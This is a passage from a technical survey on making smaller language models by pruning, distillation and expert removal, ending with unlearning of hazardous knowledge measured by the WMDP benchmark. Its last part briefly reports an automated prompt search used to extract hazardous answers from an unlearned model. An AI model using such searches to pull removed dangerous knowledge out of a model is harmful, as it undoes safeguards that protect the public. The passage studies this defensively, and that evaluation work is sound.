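| Wanda 2:4 | Two of every four weights | 61.5% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| SparseGPT | Half the weights, anywhere | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |
| Wanda | Half the weights, anywhere | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

Every pruned network scored higher than its counterpart trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens, but results were mixed against counterparts trained on 250 billion. Xu and colleagues conclude that removing individual weights keeps an advantage and that training from scratch can match the coarser pruning methods. The table supports this only partly. Sheared LLaMA and Minitron-width remove the same kinds of unit, yet one scored slightly higher than its 250-billion-token counterpart and the other slightly lower. The eight networks trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens had nearly the same number of parameters and used the same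 training text, but their scores ranged from 65.1 to 67.5 per cent, so a gap of about one point may mean little.

Even with the number of tokens matched, pruning used more compute than training from scratch. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training the 8-billion-parameter model and then retraining a pruned one of 4.5 billion took about 1.1 × 10^22 operations. Training the smaller network from scratch on 250 billion tokens took about 6.8 × 10^21. An engineer who needed only one small model and had no general model to prune would have reached about the same accuracy with less compute by starting from scratch.

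The lead also shrank as the cuts got deeper. With 81 per cent of the model removed, the pruned model did no better than a randomly initialised one after 50 billion tokens of training. This seems to conflict with the Python experiment, in which models that had lost 80 per cent or more of their neurons still beat new ones. But Llama-3.2-1B had been trained on far more than 200 billion tokens, so its surviving parts may have been more useful. Python is also a narrower target than the eight tests, so a small remnant may hold a larger share of what it requires. Neither experiment separates these explanations.

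### Scaling laws for distillation

Busbridge and colleagues asked the same question about distillation into new students. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on web text and fitted a formula for the student's loss on that text:

L_S = L_T + g · (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

g = L_T^(−c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d₁·L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's number of parameters, and D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other symbols are positive constants from the fit. The teacher's size does not appear because it mattered only through its effect on the teacher's loss.

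A better teacher lowers L_T, which helps the student, but raises g, because the teacher is harder to imitate. Past some point the rise in g outweighs the fall in L_T, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. In the formula, this gap depends on the student's ability to learn compared with the teacher's, and size is only one part of that ability. The gap may have hurt the smallest Python students of Michaud and colleagues, which were all trained to imitate the same 8-billion-parameter model and might have learned more from a weaker one.

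In these experiments, ordinary training always caught up with distillation given enough tokens, though it needed more of them for larger students. Until then, distillation was more efficient if a teacher already existed or had other uses. A student with unlimited data learns to imitate its teacher, including its faults, while a network trained on the text itself is not limited by a teacher. If the teacher had to be trained just to produce one student, training the student directly was always better.

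All of this concerns general text. In a narrow domain, data often run out long before ordinary training would catch up with distillation, which favours using a teacher. The teacher's loss on that domain should also matter more than its average loss on web text, since a model with a low average loss may be a poor teacher of contract law.

### Pruning with a teacher

Many developers now prune a model and use the original as the teacher in retraining. This goes back at least to *Structured Pruning of a BERT-based Question Answering Model* (2019), in which a teacher helped during retraining but made no notable difference when used to choose what to prune. NVIDIA's *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes cutting a model from 15 to 4 billion parameters and compares retraining with and without a teacher. The version with a teacher was clearly better, even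 though total compute was held equal and running the teacher used part of it.

They also found that cutting in two stages, with retraining between them, gave a 12 per cent better score on MMLU than cutting all at once. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) gives the capacity gap as the reason for cutting in stages. When the student is much smaller than the teacher, single-stage distillation often transfers knowledge poorly and can make training unstable. The developers therefore halved the model first, then used both the halved model and the original as teachers for the final one.

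*Ministral 3* (2026) describes the same approach on a larger scale. Mistral cut a model of 24 billion parameters to 14 billion, then 8 billion, then 3 billion, retraining after each cut with the 24-billion-parameter model as teacher. To shrink the residual stream, the developers rotated its axes towards the directions in which activity varied most, then dropped those in which it varied least. This avoids treating each original dimension as a meaningful unit. The models trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for the Qwen3 family.

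| Test | 24 billion | 14 billion | 8 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE High (reading comprehension) | 52.1 | 52.3 | 49.7 | 49.3 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |

The smallest model answered far fewer quiz questions than the original but did almost as well on reading comprehension, which suggests that stored facts account for much of a large model's size. All three smaller models beat the 24-billion-parameter one on MATH, so pruning and distillation cannot explain all of the result. The new training text probably contained more or better mathematics.

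A teacher can do harm if the retraining is very short. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) pruned a model of 1.4 billion parameters and retrained it on only 30 million tokens, three times with a teacher and three times without. When the model was pruned with no other changes, the teacher made it worse every time, raising its average score from 93.9 to 103.5 (lower is better). When the surviving weights were first adjusted to compensate for the missing ones, the teacher helped every time, and the average fell from 88.2 to 80.8. A badly damaged model may need repair before it can benefit from a teacher. Using the teacher also halved the speed of training.

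The shape of the pruned model also matters, and scores taken right after pruning may not show which shape will recover best. The Nemotron-H developers cut a model from 56 to 47 billion parameters. They ran a training trial of about 7 billion tokens on each of their three best candidates, then retrained the winner on 63 billion. They describe the trials as crucial to the choice.

### Cutting for one domain

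Most of these developers wanted a small general model. To make a narrow one, an engineer can choose which parts to cut according to how their removal affects performance on domain data. In *From Local to Global* (2025), researchers pruned Llama2-7B using about half a million tokens of medical exam questions. The model did better on such questions with 40 per cent removed this way than with 20 per cent removed by an older pruning method.

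Zhao and colleagues developed Cus-Prun (custom pruning), which prunes a model by language, domain and task. It needs no retraining and only about 50 documents for each of the three. They used it to make a Chinese medical model from a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. The pruned model kept 96 per cent of the original's score on a Chinese medical exam and 88 per cent of its general score. On Llama3-8B they also removed whole layers.

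| Parameters removed | Speed | MMLU | Average on specialised tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 63.1 | 59.7 |
| 25% | 1.3× | 51.9 | 53.3 |
| 35% | 1.5× | 50.2 | 51.4 |
| 45% | 1.8× | 48.4 | 50.6 |

Pruning the first quarter reduced accuracy far more than pruning the next fifth. Without retraining, even a fairly small cut disturbs the model. Recovery training might regain much of the accuracy lost at first, but Zhao and colleagues leave open whether it would work well on their pruned models. The pruned models' speeds are modest compared with those gained by replacing an 8-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter one.

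A model cut that deeply needs retraining, and the form of the training examples then affects how much general knowledge survives. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) pruned Qwen3-32B to make a model that sorts financial headlines into 35 kinds of event. They pruned in steps, distilling after each one, until 16 per cent of the parameters remained. The final model still did the task reasonably well, but its scores on general tests had collapsed much earlier in the pruning.

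Students that also learned to reproduce the teacher's written reasoning regained some of the general knowledge that pruning had removed, while students distilled only on the final labels lost more of it. Training on the reasoning also let the students learn from fewer examples, so someone who wants a cheap classifier would probably include it. Anyone trying to remove the other skills has a reason to leave it out, though a collapsed test score would not prove that those skills are gone.

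Much of the accuracy loss in this experiment came from the retraining. Ghita and colleagues also used distillation to make models imitate themselves, and estimate that training reduced performance about twice as much as compression did. They scored every student by its agreement with the teacher's labels, so a student that corrected one of the teacher's mistakes would have been marked wrong.

### Choosing a route and counting the cost

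Pruning with retraining is the best choice when a strong general model is freely available, domain data are limited and the model doesn't have to shrink too much. It is less suitable if the final model must be a tenth of the original's size, and unsuitable if the original's weights can't be published or shared. Distillation into a new student requires only the teacher's outputs and allows any architecture. It can also help make the removal of an unwanted skill last. Training from scratch is best when domain data are plentiful, or when there is no general model and no other use for one. The group lasso is worth trying if the engineer wants to remove other skills, but the evidence for that comes from tiny networks.

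Whether a small model saves computation overall depends on how much people use it. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose an engineer replaces a model of 8 billion parameters with a pruned one of 1 billion that does the job equally well. Each token then takes 2 × 10^9 operations instead of 1.6 × 10^10, which saves 1.4 × 10^10. Retraining the small model on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^9 operations per token, or 6 × 10^19 in total. The small model has to process about 4.3 billion tokens to save that many operations.

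A service that handles a billion tokens a day reaches that point in less than a week. A small firm that handles a million a day needs nearly 12 years, and will have replaced the model by then. The comparison doesn't include memory, and the firm may still want the small model because it fits on a cheaper machine.

The same calculation works for the other routes. If the 8-billion-parameter model is the teacher for all 10 billion training tokens, running it adds 1.6 × 10^20 operations and moves the break-even point to about 15.7 billion tokens. If a new network needs 100 billion training tokens to reach the same quality without a teacher, the break-even point is about 43 billion tokens. An engineer who tries four versions and keeps one must count the compute used for all four.

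The assumption of equal quality matters more than any of these calculations. If the small model fails on a fifth of its work, measured in tokens, and the large model has to redo it, the saving per token drops to about 1.1 × 10^10 operations, and pruning breaks even at 5.6 billion tokens. That is tolerable if someone notices the failures, but undetected bugs in a hospital's billing software could cost far more than the electricity saved.

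### Signs of failure

A cut-down model can have a low loss and still fail at its task, because easy tokens dominate the average. Suppose the solution to a problem has 200 tokens, ten of which are critical, such as the digits in a sum. If the model's chance of getting each critical token right falls from 99 to 90 per cent, its chance of getting all ten right falls from 90 to 35 per cent, but the average loss rises by only 0.005. Michaud and colleagues judged their Python models by loss alone, so a pruned model that matches the original's loss of 1.30 might still write noticeably worse programs.

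The ranking of pruned models can also depend on the measure. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, FLAP produced the pruned network with the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text, but four others had higher average accuracy.

Multiple-choice tests can also hide the damage, because the model only has to choose between given answers. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several language models and retrained them on answers written by the originals. Llama-3.1-8B kept nearly 90 per cent of its accuracy on multiple-choice tests but only 63 per cent on tasks where it had to write a solution, a program or a summary.

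Retraining all the weights of pruned models on school mathematics problems did not close the gap on new problems of the same kind.

| Model | Original | Pruned | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |

These retraining runs were short and used modest hardware, and Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that full recovery is impossible. But they also tested a 4-billion-parameter Llama that NVIDIA had made by removing half the layers and distilling on about 94 billion tokens. Even after further training, it solved only 23.9 per cent of the mathematics problems, about half their baseline score.

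To find out what had gone wrong, they removed single layers and gave the models sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, checking only the first token of the answer. Llama failed at these when certain middle layers were removed, so it had lost the ability to do arithmetic, not just the ability to write a long solution. Removing certain layers of Qwen made it write programs with unbalanced parentheses. An engineer can run such checks in minutes, and for a coding model it makes sense to execute its programs too.

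Repetitive or rambling text is the easiest sign of damage to notice, but it does not reliably show what a model has lost. Qwen and Llama still wrote largely fluent text when the researchers removed layers around those whose removal hurt mathematics and code most. Without layer 24, Mistral still gave valid answers but then kept writing.

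## Keeping only some experts of a mixture-of-experts model

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is already divided into parts, with dozens or hundreds of experts in each layer. You can delete an expert by removing its weights and its entry in the router. If each expert held one skill, you could make a coding model by finding the coding experts and deleting the others.

Saving memory is a strong reason to delete experts. A computer has to store every expert, including those that the router hardly ever picks. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, takes up about 750 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, and needs two servers with eight high-end chips each. Deleting experts doesn't reduce the amount of calculation, because the router still picks the same number of experts for each token.

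### Choosing experts from 25 examples

*Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 relies on mostly the same experts for different problems in one domain. Five coding problems were enough to identify over 90 per cent of the 128 most important experts in each layer. The lists of important experts from four sets of competition mathematics problems overlapped by more than 84 per cent.

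Their method, EASY-EP, needs 25 examples from the domain. The full model answers the 25 problems, and the engineer then runs the problems and answers through it once more, recording the output of every active expert. The score of expert i in a layer is a sum over all the tokens t:

I_i = Σ_t g_i,t · ‖e_i,t‖ · (1 − cos(h_t, h′_t))

Here g is the weight that the router gives the expert, and ‖e‖ is the length of the expert's output vector. Their product measures how much the expert can add to the residual stream. The last factor compares the stream before (h) and after (h′) the experts, and is close to zero for tokens that the experts barely change.

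Suppose the router gives expert A a weight of 0.6 and expert B a weight of 0.2, and their outputs have lengths of 1 and 5. Weight times length is 0.6 for A and 1.0 for B, so B matters more despite its lower weight. If the cosine for this token is 0.8, the token adds 0.12 to A's score and 0.20 to B's. If the cosine is 0.99, it adds only 0.006 and 0.010.

The engineer keeps the highest-scoring experts in each layer and deletes the rest, without retraining. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts per layer, plus a shared one that is always active. The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, coding, science, medicine, finance and operating a computer, with experts selected separately for each domain. The full model averaged 67.20.

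| Selection rule | 128 experts kept | 64 experts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17.44 | 3.26 |
| How often the router picks the expert | 31.59 | 2.58 |
| Total router weight | 56.49 | 8.75 |
| EASY-EP | 66.55 | 45.22 |

Removing half the experts with EASY-EP lowered the model's score by less than a point, while removing them at random ruined the model. In the dense Llama-3.2-1B, random pruning had done almost as well as careful pruning, but only after retraining, which might also have narrowed the gap here. Several scores for the simpler rules are identical to the second decimal for DeepSeek-R1 and another model, DeepSeek-V3-0324. This looks like a copying error, so the gaps between the rules may not be exact.

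Keeping only 64 experts lowered some scores far more than others. DeepSeek-R1 solved 72.81 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 77.08 per cent before pruning, but its score on medical exam questions fell from 92.66 to 26.63. DeepSeek-V3-0324, which does not write long chains of reasoning, fell only from 87.51 to 84.57 on the same medical questions. Dong and colleagues suspect that heavy pruning leaves a reasoning model's knowledge of a domain mostly intact but damages its ability to write long answers.

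The choice of examples greatly affects the result. With half the experts kept, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.17 on AIME 2024 when the examples contained both problems and the model's own answers, but only 66.00 when they contained just the problems. It scored 29.33 with mathematical text from pre-training data and zero with general web text. So the experts a model needs to solve mathematics problems are partly different from those it uses to process mathematical text.

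### Memory and speed

Dong and colleagues report that the half-size DeepSeek-R1 had 2.99 times the throughput of the full model, for prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. Throughput is the amount of text a system processes per second when it serves many requests at once. The pruned model fits on one server and the full model needs two, so they doubled the pruned model's throughput to compare the two on an equal number of chips. One server running the pruned model therefore had about 1.5 times the throughput of two servers running the full one. Much of this gain comes from no longer sending data between servers, so a model that already fits on a single server would probably gain less.

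Researchers have since pruned experts for other narrow uses, including coding (*Half the Experts, All the Code*, 2026). *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (Martin, Bandarkar and Peng, 2026) measured the memory saved by pruning GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer.

| Experts removed | Parameters | Memory in use |
|---|---|---|
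| None | 20.9 billion | 41.7 GiB |
| 50% | 11.4 billion | 23.9 GiB |
| 75% | 6.6 billion | 15.0 GiB |
| 87.5% | 4.2 billion | 10.5 GiB |

The model shrinks by slightly less than the share of experts removed, because the attention layers and the vocabulary stay the same size. In the last row, only four experts per layer remain. The router selects four experts for every token, so every token now uses all of them and the model is in effect dense.

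### Deleting a domain's own experts

A subset of experts can be good enough for mathematics even if none of them specialises in it. To look for specialists, Dong and colleagues made a list for each of three domains of the 128 experts per layer with the highest router weight. They then deleted the experts that appeared on only one list.

| Experts deleted | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
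|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.08 | 70.91 | 63.32 |
| Mathematics only | 67.33 | 69.19 | 65.27 |
| Coding only | 78.67 | 71.72 | 55.68 |
| Science only | 79.33 | 59.09 | 61.07 |

Deleting the mathematics-only experts lowered the mathematics score by 9.75 points and the science score by 1.72, while the coding score rose slightly. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a drop of 9.75 points is about three problems. But the same pattern appears in all three domains, so chance is an unlikely explanation. At least some of DeepSeek-R1's experts matter much more for one domain than for the others.

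Still, the model solved two-thirds of the competition problems without any of its mathematics-only experts. Most of what it needs for mathematics must be in experts that also rank high in other domains, or in parts the deletion did not touch, such as the attention layers. When Dong and colleagues chose the experts by EASY-EP scores instead, the lists overlapped more and the deletions did less damage in two of the three domains. Mathematics fell only to 72.67 and coding to 62.27, but science fell to 58.23.

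### Subjects, geometry or word types

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, doubt that experts specialise in subjects at all. They tested three MoE models with 7 to 30 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from nine subject areas. In the layers they describe in detail, a group of two to five experts, which they call the standing committee, received 30 to 70 per cent of the router's total weight, and its members were largely the same whatever the subject. The router often sent words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" to committee members, while it spread technical terms over many other experts.

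They also blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. Accuracy fell from 39 per cent to 12, 9 or 3 per cent, depending on the layer, and the model gave no answer in more than a third of cases. The committee is evidently important, though they acknowledge that they did not compare the effect with that of blocking other experts.

Their measurements may exaggerate how many experts the subjects share. They normally recorded the router's choice at the last token of each question, and in a multiple-choice test that token is probably similar whether the question is about law or biology. Dong and colleagues recorded the router's choices throughout whole worked solutions, and found that the 16 experts with the highest weight in each layer were largely different for mathematics, science and coding.

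*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) explains routing by the geometry of a model's internal representations. A router scores each expert by multiplying the list of numbers that represents the current token by a fixed matrix, so two tokens with similar numbers must get similar scores and, usually, the same experts. For example, the first layer of GPT-OSS-20B sent the word "apple" to mostly the same experts whether it appeared in an everyday sentence or in a passage about programming. In later layers, where the numbers reflect more of the context, the two uses shared fewer experts.

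This account allows for some specialisation by subject. Mathematical texts tend to produce different internal activity from general web text, and the researchers confirmed that the two also tend to use different experts. But they found no such specialisation by individual problem when they compared 60 reasoning models' solutions to 30 competition problems. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60 per cent of their most-used experts, no more than one model's solutions to two different problems.

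That figure makes the overlap look smaller than it is, because it divides the number of shared experts by the number that appear on either list. Two lists of equal length with three-quarters of their members in common score 60 per cent. The figure also comes from comparing single solutions, whereas EASY-EP adds up scores over 25 of them, which should average out much of the variation.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also found that a model's routing on a prompt does not predict its routing on the answer. For some pairs of prompts, the model used nearly identical experts until it began to write its answers, then used different ones. This helps explain why EASY-EP did worse with problems alone than with problems and answers.

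In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) give the most concrete evidence that experts don't specialise by subject. They trained an ordinary MoE model with 14 billion parameters and sorted tokens from 12,000 documents into 32 groups according to which experts processed them. The groups corresponded to types of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. A document on any subject contains all of these, so it needs nearly all the experts. A subset chosen for mathematics would lack some of the experts that handle common words.

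Whole experts may also be too large a unit to select. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) attributes specialisation to neurons within and across experts, and tests this by deleting neurons instead of whole experts. Six models kept 90 to 98 per cent of their performance with three-quarters of these neurons, but 44 to 88 per cent with half. The pruning used one set of neurons for all domains, so the results mainly show that many neurons are dispensable and give little evidence about which domain each one serves.

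### EMO: training experts to work in groups

Wang, Bhagia and Min designed EMO so that its experts would specialise by subject during training. They made the model pick experts for all the tokens in a document from the same pool, because those tokens usually share a subject. They wanted to avoid using subject labels, which are hard to obtain and would fix the domains in advance.

For each token t, the router first computes a probability p_t for every expert, as in an ordinary MoE model. EMO averages these probabilities over the T tokens of the document and selects the d experts with the highest averages:

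D = Top-d( (1/T) · Σ_t p_t )

EMO then sets the probabilities of all experts outside the document's pool, D, to zero and rescales the probabilities of those in the pool to add up to one. Each token uses the experts with the highest probabilities in the pool, plus one shared expert that is always active.

Here is a small example with four experts, two tokens, a pool of two and one active expert per token.

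| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Second token | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.225 |

The pool consists of A and C. An ordinary model would send the second token to D, but EMO has to send it to C, whose rescaled probability is 0.35 / 0.45, or about 0.78. Over many documents, experts that share pools learn to process all of a subject's text, including its prepositions.

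The pool size used in training affects how well subsets of different sizes work later. In a shorter trial with a fixed pool of 32 experts, the model scored 36.6 per cent on MMLU with 32 experts, 29.6 with 8 and 33.6 with all of them. EMO therefore draws a random pool size for each document, between the number of experts active per token and the total number of routed experts. In the trial, this raised the scores to 37.0 per cent with 32 experts, 33.7 with 8 and 38.1 with all of them.

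EMO also changes load balancing, a training penalty that stops the router from sending most tokens to a few experts. Developers often compute this penalty over only a few documents at a time, which pushes each document's tokens towards many experts. This conflicts with the pool, which restricts them to a few, and training becomes unstable. EMO computes the penalty over many documents, so a document about medicine can use one pool and a document about politics another, as long as every expert receives enough tokens overall.

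EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for each token, and 128 experts per layer. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it on 1 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a final phase, and trained an ordinary MoE model in the same way for comparison. For each subject, they used a small set of example questions to choose which experts to keep, and deleted the rest. EMO's performance fell by about 1 percentage point with 25 per cent of its experts and about 3 points with 12.5 per cent. The ordinary model's performance fell by about 10 and 15 points. Choosing the ordinary model's experts with EASY-EP helped when many were kept, but performance still fell sharply with small subsets.

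When EMO's tokens were grouped by the experts that processed them, the groups corresponded to topics such as health, US politics and film reviews. Training can evidently make a model's experts specialise in subjects. This agrees with the results on dense models, where the spread of a skill also depended on training.

The pool constraint has a small cost when all the experts are available.

| Test | Ordinary MoE | EMO |
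|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

These are weak models by current standards, and nobody has shown that EMO works as well at the size of DeepSeek-R1. After losing 15 points on MMLU, the ordinary model does hardly better than guessing. EMO's subsets also did poorly on the miscellaneous questions in MMLU's "other" category, where smaller models trained from scratch beat them. The averages exclude this category because it is not a narrow domain.

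Changing the training method late helps an existing ordinary MoE model somewhat. Wang, Bhagia and Min took the ordinary model after its 1 trillion tokens of training and added document pools only for the last 50 billion. This version scored 38.8 per cent on MMLU with a quarter of its experts and 42.3 per cent with all of them. The loss of 3.5 points is between EMO's and the ordinary model's.

### Why the results differ

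DeepSeek-R1 lost almost no performance when EASY-EP removed half its experts, while the ordinary 14-billion-parameter model broke down when it kept a quarter of its experts. Much of this apparent conflict disappears when both models keep the same share of experts. The numbers in the table are only roughly comparable because they come from different tests.

| Model and use | Experts per layer | Share kept | Retraining | Points lost |
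|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, several domains | 256 | 50% | No | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, several domains | 256 | 25% | No | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, several domains | 256 | 25% | No | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, translation | 32 | 50% | No | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, translation | 32 | 31% | No | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, translation | 32 | 25% | Yes | 4 |
| Ordinary 14-billion model, exam subjects | 128 | 25% | No | about 10 |
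| EMO, exam subjects | 128 | 25% | No | about 1 |

Many of a large model's experts seem to be unnecessary for any given use. Dong and colleagues also chose a single set of 128 experts per layer for all their domains together, and DeepSeek-R1 still averaged 61.47, over 90 per cent of its original score. A good result with half the experts therefore doesn't require much specialisation. With a quarter of the experts, there is less redundancy, and it matters more whether each domain has its own experts.

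The number of experts doesn't explain the differences by itself. Dong and colleagues suggest that a model with 256 small experts per layer, such as DeepSeek-R1, can specialise more than earlier models with eight large ones. But the ordinary model that Wang, Bhagia and Min trained has 128, four times as many as GPT-OSS-20B, and its experts still specialised by word type. DeepSeek-R1 is almost 50 times as large as Wang, Bhagia and Min's model, and no experiment has varied model size and the number of experts separately.

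Which experts can be removed also depends on the task. Translation may need fewer of the experts that store facts, because it depends mostly on the input text and on fluent writing. Martin and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-20B's experts using four languages, and the pruned model did about as well in Russian, Spanish and Mandarin, which were not among the four. They kept more experts in the first and last layers, where language-specific processing is concentrated. Varying the number of experts by layer in a similar way reduced the half-size DeepSeek-R1's coding score from 61.11 to 44.31, so a rule that works for translation may fail for programming.

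Retraining repairs some kinds of damage better than others. Before retraining, the heavily pruned translators often wrote malformed text or repeated themselves endlessly, though many of their successful translations were still good. Training on 10,000 translations by the original model fixed many of these faults. But fine-tuning did not close the performance gap between the ordinary 14-billion-parameter model's subsets and EMO's. A model built for the task can also outperform a pruned one. With 4.2 billion parameters left, the pruned GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.871 on a translation test where 1 is perfect, while TranslateGemma-4B, which is about the same size, scored 0.945.

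### What the remaining experts can still do

None of these methods selects experts for being bad at other domains. Dong and colleagues tested some of their half-size models outside the domain they had pruned them for, and the models kept a good deal of ability there.

| Domain used for pruning | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 77.08 | 63.32 | 70.91 | 92.66 | 82.10 |
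| Mathematics | 79.17 | 46.11 | 46.91 | 46.43 | 58.20 |
| Coding | 38.00 | 61.11 | 39.90 | 41.79 | 53.00 |
| Science | 64.64 | 53.59 | 70.12 | 75.88 | 57.50 |

The model pruned for coding still solved 38 per cent of the competition mathematics problems, and the one pruned for science answered three-quarters of the medical exam questions. Both would be cheaper to run, but neither is narrow. As with pruned dense models, the low scores don't prove that a skill is gone.

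Martin and colleagues tested their translators only on translation, and Wang, Bhagia and Min tested each of EMO's subsets on the subject they had chosen it for. EMO's separate topic groups make it more plausible that a mathematics subset would be poor at medicine, but every subset includes the same shared expert and attention layers, which were also trained on medical documents. An engineer who needs a model without medical knowledge would have to test the model for that knowledge directly, or use a method designed for removal, such as REX, which adds removable experts to a model.

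## Removing an unwanted skill after training, and checking that it is gone

Pruning for one domain can leave other skills partly intact, so a developer who needs to remove a skill must target it directly. Unlearning does this by training the model to do badly on the forget set while still doing well on the retain set. Group lasso training did something similar for tiny parity networks, but the skills that developers most want to remove from language models, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, are far more entangled with the model's other skills.

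The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, so random guessing gets about 25 per cent right. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to hazardous information or is closely related to it, and experts removed anything too sensitive to publish. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

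### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step on the forget set, so the model gives the correct tokens lower and lower probabilities. It is easy to implement, but Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, point out that it also disrupts unrelated knowledge. The parameters that help a model predict a passage about toxins include those it uses for grammar and ordinary chemistry, and gradient ascent changes all of them to make that prediction worse.

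Many developers therefore add a term for the retain set. The version called gradient difference minimises

L = −L_forget + L_retain

The first term has no lower limit, because a token's probability can always get closer to zero. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used this method to remove Korean from a small model that they had trained on English and Korean. Its loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to 35. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a loss of about 12.5, so the model had gone beyond losing its ability to predict Korean and was assigning near-certain probability to wrong tokens. Another method, maximum entropy, trains the model towards equal probabilities on the forget set, and it took the loss to 12.4.

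Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried both kinds of gradient ascent on Qwen3.5, an MoE model with 35 billion parameters. Plain gradient ascent lowered the model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 83.2 per cent to 25.0, the level of guessing. But its score on MMLU, the test of broad knowledge, also fell, from 82.4 to 28.1, and it could no longer solve any school mathematics problems. Gradient difference kept MMLU at 81.2 but barely lowered the biology score, to 81.0. When they used gradient difference to remove cybersecurity knowledge instead, the score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell from 57.6 to 36.9, but the model again solved no school mathematics problems.

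### RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity instead of its output. It minimises

L = E_forget ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the activity at one chosen layer for token t, and h₀(t) is the original model's activity at the same layer and token. The first term pushes the activity on forget text towards a single meaningless point, c·u, where u is a fixed random direction and c sets how far along it the point lies. The second term keeps the activity on retain text close to the original model's, and α sets the weight of this term. Li and colleagues also describe a version called CUT, which replaces the random direction with one computed by subtracting the model's activity on "You are an expert at" a hazardous subject from its activity on "You are a novice at" the same subject.

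They needed to change only the chosen layer and the two before it. The later layers keep their weights but receive activity they can't use.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

This balances forgetting against retained ability much better than gradient ascent does, but it still damages knowledge entangled with what is removed. Suppose the activity at the chosen layer consists of two numbers. A passage about a dangerous virus produces (3, 1) and a vaccine leaflet produces (2.8, 1.2). Training has to move the first to (0, 6) and leave the second alone, but the easiest changes to the weights will move both. The retain set can prevent this only for the kinds of text it contains. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia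 articles, because retain text from the same subjects as the hazardous material tended to teach the model that material again. Zephyr kept its college biology and computer science but lost much of its introductory virology and computer security. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) similarly criticises methods like RMU for disturbing activity without regard to which features it carries, although different kinds of knowledge overlap there.

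### Suppression and removal

A model can score low on WMDP because it has lost the knowledge or because something stops it from using that knowledge. To check for the second possibility, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the model's internal activity, and these did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer two hazardous questions. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model and failed after 2,500 on the unlearned one. They concluded that CUT does more than hide knowledge superficially.

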